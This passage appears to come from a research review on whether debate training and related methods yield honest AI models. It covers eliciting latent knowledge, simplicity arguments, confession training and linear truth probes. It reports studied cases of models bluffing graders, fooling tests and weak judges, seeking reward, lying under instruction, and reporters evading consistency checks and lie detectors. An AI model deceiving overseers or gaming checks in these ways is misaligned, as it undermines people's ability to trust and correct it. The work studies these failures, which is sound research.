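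But if a good opponent can expose some of the four false statements, the persuasion-maximizing debater has to know which ones, and that takes much of the honest debater's knowledge. The two policies then share nearly all their parts, so a preference for short descriptions gives little reason to expect one over the other.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known analysis of this problem concerns a model that answers questions without an opponent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show if it takes various actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. But a plan could let a thief swap the diamond for a fake. The video would still look good, although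 the AI must in some sense know about the swap to predict the video.

The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of the AI's world model that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator looks at the predicted video, predicts what a person watching it would believe, and reports that. Both give the right answer whenever people would get it right. If the AI finds a way to steal the diamond that nobody could notice, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it's safe.

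Christiano's essay *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the human side in symbols. If q is the question, ω what the person observes, s a possible state of the world and O(s) what the person would observe in that state, then an ideal human reasoner gives

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The person works out how likely each state is, given the observations, and then describes the result. The human simulator does the same calculation. A direct translator would instead use the AI's own probabilities, expressed in terms the person understands.

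More feedback of the same kind can't distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator. If people sometimes label an answer wrongly, feedback favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It also doesn't rule out a preference based on something other than behaviour, such as the length of the policy's description, so the simplicity argument is still relevant.

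Using debate to help people label the answers doesn't remove the problem either. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, the reporter can simulate people who have had that help, and it would still answer wrongly about a theft that depends on something the AI understands and they don't.

### Which has the shorter description?

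At first sight, the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. It only has to identify how each human concept is represented in the AI's world model, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity to take advantage of this difference.

Their objection is that the direct translator gets longer as the AI's world model becomes larger and stranger. If the AI thinks about a room in terms of atoms, or of the fields physicists use to describe atoms, then answering "how many people are in the room?" may need a very complicated translation. The human simulator's length depends only on how people reason, so it stays the same as the AI grows, and for a large enough AI it is shorter than the direct translator.

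Christiano has also given an example, with invented figures, in which the human simulator is simpler than the honest policy. The world model takes a trillion bits to describe. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the policy has to specify how language relates to the world model. Predicting people's answers takes only another 1,000 bits, because the world model already contains people and the policy just has to point to what they would say. If each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a policy, the 9,000-bit difference makes training overwhelmingly more likely to find the human simulator.

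Whether honest reporting is the simplest policy depends a lot on whether the debater would have a model of the judge anyway. It would have most of one, since a language model learns a great deal about human opinion from its training text, and debate training teaches it more about the judge. But honest reporting needs a translation from the model's concepts into our words, and the model may already have most of that too, because it gets many of its concepts from human writing.

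Description length also differs from running time. A short program can find the billionth prime number but takes a while to run, while a table of primes is very long but gives the answer at once. Christiano and colleagues think running time gives more reason to hope that training will favor honesty. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so a direct translator may only have to look up the answer, while a human simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the situation to answer even one question.

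This advantage can also disappear, because the training questions may be easy for a human simulator, and looking up an answer in a vast world model may be slow. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could answer a question about an encrypted message, for example. Still, Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make honest reporting faster.

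They also consider rewarding a reporter for answering early in the AI's calculations. The AI works out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out whether anyone will notice, so an honest reporter could answer sooner. But suppose the thief first rigs the camera and only then decides whether to steal. The AI then works out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether it is, so a dishonest reporter could answer first.

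These objections all describe possible worlds in which a method fails, because Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case. The objections show that a preference for simple or fast policies can't guarantee honesty, which is much weaker than showing that training will usually produce a human simulator. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that such a worst-case method exists.

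### Making the human simulator more costly

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another 2021 essay, Christiano hoped that honest answers would be "a natural thing for our AI to learn". He reported that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this to work. He was less sure, because predicting people's answers is also natural for an AI to learn.

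*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes testing a language model that has learned both French and English by asking it in English about French sentences. In this test, the trainers can check its answers about grammar and word meanings but not about tone. They train it to answer the questions they can check, then ask whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it has some information about tone, and the test measures whether its answers reflect that information.

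Christiano guessed that such simple training wouldn't make the model honest about tone. He thought success was more likely if the trainers also penalised implausible answers about tone. They could compare the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning, or check whether answers about the same expression agree across contexts. A model that passes these checks either tells the truth or makes things up very convincingly. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and meanings, doing the same for tone might be the easiest thing to learn. He gave a strong positive result about even odds. He also warned that honest answers about French resemble text the model has already seen, so success there might not carry over to questions that no human can answer.

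Christiano and colleagues later applied consistency checks to the vault. If two nearly identical plans both tamper with the camera, but only one does so visibly, a human simulator reports tampering in the visible case and denies it in the other, which should look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to consider every other case that someone might compare with the present one, and there could be exponentially many. A direct translator can handle each case separately because the facts are already consistent.

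This is close to the reasoning behind cross-examination, except that the checks are supposed to influence which policy training finds. It has a similar problem, because a dishonest reporter only has to look consistent under the checks that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. The work needed to look consistent may also depend on people's checks rather than on the size of the AI's world model, so for a large enough AI, cheating could again take less work than translating. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

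The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how easily a reporter can get around a badly chosen check. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, as honest answers should. But a dishonest reporter can use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary as much as the check requires but are no more honest.

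Christiano also proposed a way to offset the extra complexity of honesty. The model would learn both to answer honestly and to predict people's answers, and training would require the two to agree on questions that people can answer reliably. Very few possible models of human behaviour would meet that requirement, so it supplies much of the information about people that the world model would otherwise need to specify. In his example, which uses invented figures, this saves about 10,000 bits, as many as honest answering adds. At best this makes honesty as simple as predicting human answers, so he added a more careful labelling process that catches some human errors and favours honesty. He doubted that the details would hold up. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, described numerous problems and some fixes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

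### How strong is the preference for simple functions?

Neural networks seem to have a simplicity bias. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. The same simple functions came up again and again, even though there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, a repeat would be extraordinarily rare.

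A 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues is closer to the choice between two reporters. They joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or a truck. In training the digit always matched the vehicle, so a network could have learned to recognise either one. The networks learned the digit, which is easier, and ignored the vehicle. When the researchers later mixed up the digits so that they no longer matched the vehicles, accuracy fell to about chance.

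So when two rules fit the training data equally well, a network may learn only the simpler one. Nobody knows whether honesty is the simpler rule for a debater. Both experiments also used networks that started from random weights, while a debater starts as a trained language model, so how much training must change that model to produce a policy may matter more than the policy's total length.

The tie is also artificial. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that training maximises average reward R minus a penalty λ for each bit of description length L. Lying then wins whenever

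R(lying) − R(honesty) > λ × [L(lying) − L(honesty)].

In the vault example, both reporters earn the same reward during training, so the left side is zero and the difference in simplicity determines which one training finds. In a debate, the left side is above zero when lying fools the judge often enough, so a small difference in simplicity may not matter.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how reward can determine whether training finds honest reporting. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a computer program is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it says the program is correct, it is rewarded without any check, so it can bluff by calling a faulty program correct and always be rewarded.

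Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a working example of the bug, and p the probability that the model's example works. Honesty earns pr on average, so it should survive when pr/b is above 1. One model's examples worked 73.5% of the time, so for that model r has to be at least 1.36 times b. In seven set-ups, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In runs that started below 1, honesty usually collapsed unless the model got better at the task quickly enough.

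The reward a model was first trained on also affected its honesty. On a set of logic puzzles, models trained from the start with pr/b at 0.92 gave the honest answer on 20% to 47% of the items where bluffing was advantageous. When Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the same model under a more generous reward and then lowered the reward until pr/b was 0.92, it stayed at least 67% honest. If honesty had been a much simpler policy, the size of the reward and the order of training should have mattered less. In one of the puzzle set-ups, a probe could still read the truth from a model that had collapsed into bluffing, so the bluffing there doesn't seem to come from ignorance.

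Long training can also make honesty depend on a model's beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what earns reward. A version from late in training broke promises in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. An earlier version showed only a small difference. The later version seems to use its beliefs about the grader to decide whether to be honest, which proponents of the simplicity argument hope training will avoid.

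### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tested the idea that honesty is easy, but under much friendlier conditions. In its method, called confessions, a model does a task and then writes a separate account of where it broke the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reported the announcement in December and described the method as a proof of concept.

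In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, as summarised by the ML Safety Newsletter, researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, but 25% of the time they trained its confession instead. Another model judged whether the confession was accurate, and an accurate confession earned the reward whether or not GPT-5 had misbehaved. Confessing therefore never reduced its reward for the task.

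In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) call honesty the "path of least resistance". In their programming example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, the model could try to fool the judge too, perhaps also with a 50% chance of success, or it could show how it cheated, which is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

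OpenAI said that, averaged over its tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. In a more revealing experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the task and the confession. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate during training, until nearly all were right. The same judge could easily check a failure once the model had pointed it out.

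Some confessions were wrong, and this was more likely when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. ML Safety Newsletter attributes all the observed failures to confusion. In Barak and colleagues' later tests, training generally made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour, but results seemed to get worse on a test where the model had a motive to do badly. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid a high score. A model may also leave out a problem that the confession form doesn't cover.

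A model that confesses more isn't always more honest. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Rewarding accuracy should discourage false confessions if the judge can recognise them.

Other researchers have tried to get honesty without a separate reward for each task. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from general training against deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that task. These methods make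 honesty easier to obtain, but they train for it directly.

A debate verdict is a very different reward, because a debater that admits its answer is wrong will normally lose. Even if a debater assigned a false answer wins only 20% of the time, it gets more reward for lying than for confessing, however easy the confession is to write and check. A debater that can choose its answer still has a reason not to mention weaknesses in its argument. The confession experiment supports one part of the theory, that even a weak judge can check a flaw once someone has found it, but it doesn't show that a debater will become honest when honesty isn't rewarded.

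Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what happens when the reward ignores whether a model admits failure. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters played an arithmetic game in which it combined four numbers to reach a target. It had first learned from examples to admit when it failed. Feng and colleagues then trained it 20 times with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzles. Across those runs, it ended up solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from about 26% to 90%.

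The average admission rate fell slightly, from 68% at the start to 63%, rising in ten runs and falling in the other ten, so there was no general drift towards honesty. Runs that differed only by tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic had admission rates from 19% to 85%. Ending an answer without comment may be even simpler than admitting failure, so this isn't a clean comparison between honesty and lying. But a strong preference for honest reporting should still have shown up when the reward didn't interfere.

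Feng and colleagues saw the same instability in a behaviour unrelated to honesty. They trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" some of the time, with no rule about when. After further training, some runs never said it and others said it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles also made its admissions more consistent, though the 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved fewer puzzles.

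## Do language models represent truth in a single way?

Language models probably don't represent truth in a single way. For simple facts, researchers can usually find one pattern of internal activity that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. The same pattern often fails, or swaps true and false, when a claim takes several steps to check or when the model is playing a role.

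Whether a model represents truth in a single way affects how simple honest reporting is, because a direct translator has to read the model's beliefs from its internal representations. One short rule is enough if the model marks everything it believes in the same way, but the rule gets longer if beliefs about cities, sums and chemistry are marked differently. A fully unified representation would be one direction that works for every topic, phrasing, task and supposed speaker, and for negated sentences.

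### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding truth in these numbers. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations h at the end of each one, and subtract the average μ. They then look for the weights w that make

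p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

match the labels as closely as possible. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. The weights w are the truth direction.

In a hypothetical model with only two activations, which average zero, true statements such as "Paris is in France" produce (1, 2), and false ones such as "Paris is in Japan" produce (−1, −2). A probe with w = (1, 2) gives the true statement a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which converts to a 99.3% probability of being true. It gives the false one −5, or 0.7%.

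If we add the word "not", with "Paris is not in Japan" at (1, −2) and "Paris is not in France" at (−1, 2), the same probe gives the true sentence −3 and the false one 3, so it gets both wrong. In this model, the first activation tracks whether the whole sentence is true, while the second tracks whether it would be true without "not". A probe trained without negations can't distinguish them. If researchers train it on both kinds of sentence, it learns to use only the first activation and gets all four sentences right.

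Researchers usually score probes with AUROC, the measure Pacchiardi and colleagues used for their lie detector. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false statements above true ones almost every time, as the toy probe does with negations.

### Searching for truth without labels

People can only label statements they are able to check, and debate is meant for questions they can't. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and adjusts the activations so that a probe can't simply read off the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts, training minimises the average of

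[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe for giving probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 for both answers has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

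But many features other than truth also take opposite values on a statement and its negation. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this objection in 2023, and later that year Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of it. Suppose each question about a film review includes Alice's opinion of whether the review is positive or negative. A probe that gives 1 to Alice's opinion and 0 to the opposite has a loss of exactly zero, even if Alice is always wrong. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the review's real sentiment.

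Newer label-free methods have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists prominent features other than truth as one of the main problems for such methods. They seem to recover whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which might be an opinion when the question is disputed.

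### Negation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using short, uncontroversial claims about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. When they plotted the model's activations along the two directions in which these varied most, the true and false statements formed separate clusters, and a probe trained on one topic often worked on another. They also shifted the activations along the direction separating true from false statements when the model was about to label a statement. Shifting them towards "true" made the model more likely to label a false statement "true". Shifting them the other way had the opposite effect on true statements, so the model was using this direction, at least for this task.

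Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that earlier probes failed on negated sentences. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why in 2024, with an account that the toy example follows. They model the activations of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G works for both kinds of sentence, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". In the toy model, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The general direction still holds up well on simple claims. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it in 15 models and tested it on 200 new statements, and it scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

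Whether a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain statements about cities. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but up to about the tenth layer they scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers they worked on both. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, and t_P faded after that. So the two-dimensional picture may describe a stage in processing at which the model has computed whether Paris is in Japan but has not finished applying the "not".

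### From one task to another

Checking a fact about a city takes one or two steps. Poulis and colleagues made the task harder with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements like this scored 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on lists of two but scored only 0.57 on lists of five. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with one operation did well on new ones, and even on statements about cities, with an average of 0.96. But probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

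The truth direction also depended on phrasing. In the early and middle layers, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared the directions for whole sets of exam questions, covering general science, biology and common misconceptions, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are at right angles. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained on a mixture of all its tasks except one, and performance on the missing task still fell substantially.

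The best case for a more general representation of truth comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and what most people accept as ethical. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The probes also worked on some tests in which a model lies for a purpose, such as hiding insider trading.

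The probes scored about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. In the first, flattery, the model answered a science question and then switched its answer when a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred another. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because the user expected a false one. A probe that detected literal falsehood should have scored near 0 on this second test, so a score of 0.55 means that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the researchers' definition of a lie.

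A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that training on a narrow set of examples fails to pick out the general one. They also argue that the ordinary cosine understates how closely directions are related. Each list of activations in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers, but the data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and the rest add noise to the comparison. A similarity measure that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

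But a probe that works across tasks may not have found a representation the model shares between them. In the two-activation example, suppose truth about cities moves only the first activation and truth about sums moves only the second. The representations have nothing in common, but a probe with w = (1, 1) gets both right. It would fail on chemistry if truth about chemistry moved only a third activation. This would explain why a probe trained on a mixture of tasks can do well on those tasks but poorly on one left out. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility, because shifting a smaller model's activations along their general direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while shifting them along most of the specialised directions made it slightly better.

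### Why would a model learn truth at all?

Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, and a lot of text is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why they might still come to represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page has just said that Madrid is the capital of Norway, its next claim is less likely to be true, so a model that tracks this will predict the page better. The researchers reproduced the effect in a very small, one-layer model, which first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones.

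This is a good reason to expect some general truth direction in models that nobody trained to be honest. But a model predicts text better by tracking whether the current writer gets things right. Information about what a flat-earther would say next is as useful for this training as information about the shape of the Earth, so it would be unsurprising if the model mixed up what is true with what the writer would say.

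### When the model plays a role

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, the probe's readings reversed. The probe might have been tracking which answer was expected instead of which was true, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data to rule this out.

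The new probe also reversed in longer conversations, but only on the subject under discussion. In one script, the model gradually endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, while those for questions about chakras flipped. The model's answers changed in the same way. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, though it still got 95% of the general questions right. A story that was plainly science fiction had much less effect.

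In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a debate with assigned sides, but nobody knows whether machines are conscious, so the result may not apply to plainer facts. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a part and hadn't changed its mind. Even so, a probe that tracks the part can't show what the model would believe if it weren't playing one. Contrast-consistent search did no better in these conversations, usually scoring below chance on questions about the topic under discussion.

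Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much more stability. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous ether carries light. Training the model to speak in character raised these claims by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. When challenged, the model maintained the claims just 14.2% of the time, often abandoning them while still in character.

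Deeper training had larger effects. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook, and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the claims by 0.124, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The biggest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. False claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It seems that a model can say false things fluently with little change to its truth direction, but that some kinds of training do change it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) likewise found that models came to believe false documents they were trained on, even some labelled as false, but not when the training had them pretend the documents were true.

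### When the model has to lie

Experiments on lying have a problem similar to the one with negation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which it sees a secret 0 or 1, tells an ally the truth and tells a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, the two are opposites, and the probe scored 0.006, which suggests it had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give.

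A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not hidden or lost the secret number. But the number was also written in the prompt, so the probe may just have been detecting a stored copy. In a harder version, the model had to work the number out by comparing two queues. A probe could still recover it, though only in deeper layers. That version is a weaker test because no model lied reliably in it.

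von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on personas that reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most of the probes looked good as long as the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona. But then a probe can succeed by noticing which prompt came first. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the persona's prompt. In a separate test, they made the true answer break a formatting instruction that the false answer obeyed. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

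| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| A large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
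| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores near 0 in the last column suggest that the earlier probes had learned to detect obedience. This is plausible because developers train models to be honest, so an honest answer is normally an obedient one. The researchers trained their own probe, shown in the bottom row, partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth no longer went together. It scored at least 0.9 on the personas in all three models they tested. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model keeps some record of the facts while it denies them.

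The new probe may not hold steady in a long debate. It did so when Gemma 3 27B was given a persona in a one-line prompt and gave a single short answer. Lampinen's probe, tested on the same model, flipped after several rounds of conversation. Both probes' training data included forced wrong answers, but the probes differed in other ways, such as which word they read. Nobody has tried the new probe on Lampinen's conversations.

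### Do larger models have a clearer truth direction?

A probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on models' answers to "Did you lie?" also generally detected lies better in more capable models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.68 on Qwen3-4B, 0.76 on Qwen3-32B and 0.92 on the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the probe reached 0.82 on the small Qwen3.5-4B, higher than on Qwen3-32B.

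Larger models' representations of truth can also change more. In Lampinen's conversations, the representation flipped most clearly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, less clearly in the 12-billion version, and hardly at all in the 4-billion version. A larger model may represent facts more accurately and also be better at playing a role.

Training a model to be a chat assistant also seems to affect how it represents truth. Ying and colleagues found that in Llama 70B before chat training, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattering lies. In the chat version, they scored 0.62. Probes for plain facts do worst on these lies, which is unfortunate because flattery is a natural strategy for a debater trained to please a judge.

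### Whose truth is it?

A direction that separates true claims from false ones might track the facts, the model's beliefs, popular opinion or the speaker's view. Most standard tests can't distinguish these because they use claims like "Paris is in France", on which all four agree.

The speaker's view is the easiest to rule out, at least for short exchanges. Von Klinski's team also told the model to play characters with private false beliefs, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. Several earlier probes did badly on this test, with scores as low as 0.62 for those trained on plain facts, but the new one scored 1.000. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on those models' middle layers still usually gave the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in scores between truthful and untruthful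 prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

There is less evidence on whether probes detect truth or popular opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their uncontroversial statements couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed". In a related test, von Klinski's team made false answers more probable than true ones by showing the model a run of rewarded wrong answers, and the new probe still identified the true ones. But this only shows that the probe doesn't measure how likely the model is to say something. A proper test would use claims that many people believe but the model can identify as false, such as "we use only 10% of our brains", alongside true claims that many people reject.

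Belief and fact are hardest to separate, because researchers usually discard the questions that a model gets wrong. Von Klinski's team define a model's belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, and they deliberately keep only the cases where that belief is correct. A probe trained on correct labels could in principle be right where the assistant is wrong, or it could repeat the assistant's mistakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is hard to establish what a model believes, because what it says depends so much on context and the role it is playing.

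The results best fit a direction that represents what the model would say in its usual persona, which for easy facts is nearly always the truth. This seems to be one of several overlapping directions, and researchers have to choose their training examples carefully to find it. The evidence is much weaker for claims that take many steps to check. The counting and arithmetic results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may do better, but these small ones already failed on a list of five cities. A debater judging a hundred-step argument may have no single internal signal for whether the argument is true or false.

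## Would a shared representation of truth make lying harder?

Even if a model has one clear internal signal for truth, that signal probably makes lying only a little harder, because the model also needs it to lie. Lying is hard mainly when the lie has to agree with many other answers.

The case that a shared representation of truth would make lying harder extends the simplicity argument. If the model has already worked out the true answer, a lying debater has to block it and put something else in its place, then do this again for every question the lie affects.

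But a liar also relies on the truth to decide what to deny and to predict where an opponent will attack. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will still judge about half of them correctly by guessing. To be wrong 95% of the time, it has to work out the right answer and then give the other one. A clearer representation of truth could therefore produce better liars as well as better honest debaters.

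### Reversing one answer and reversing ten

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about a railway bridge. For each question i, it computes a truth value tᵢ, which is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. It answers yes whenever sᵢ × tᵢ is positive. An honest model has sᵢ = 1 for every question, while a lying model has sᵢ = −1 for the question it lies about. Both use the same truth value, so the lie requires only a change in the sign of sᵢ.

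Suppose an opponent asks whether the bridge had opened by 1850, by 1860, and so on up to 1940. It opened in 1895, so the true answers are five noes followed by five yeses. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the ten questions, but only 11 are consistent, because the answers can change at most once, from no to yes. A liar that reverses every answer says that the bridge had opened by 1850 but hadn't opened by 1900. A liar that reverses only the answer for 1870 says that it had opened by 1870 but not by 1880. To claim consistently that the bridge opened in 1875, the liar must reverse only the answers for 1880 and 1890.

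A lying model can't determine from the truth values alone which two answers to reverse. It also needs the false date, and with that date it can lie more easily by replacing 1895 with 1875 before it computes any answers. Its usual process for comparing dates then produces ten consistent answers without reversing any truth values.

This works only for answers that the model computes from the stored date. If it learned separately that the ferry stopped in 1895 and that a newspaper photographed the opening that year, it has to change those facts too in order to lie consistently. How hard that is depends on how the model organises what it knows. A truth signal doesn't determine this, because it marks whether each claim is true, not which claims depend on one another.

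Real models don't seem to have a clean minus sign even for single answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements either correctly or incorrectly. These are the shares of statements that two of the models assessed correctly:

| Model and instruction | Simple statements | Statements with "not" | Two claims joined by "and" |
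|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthful | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deceptive | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B, truthful | 98% | 95% | 95% |
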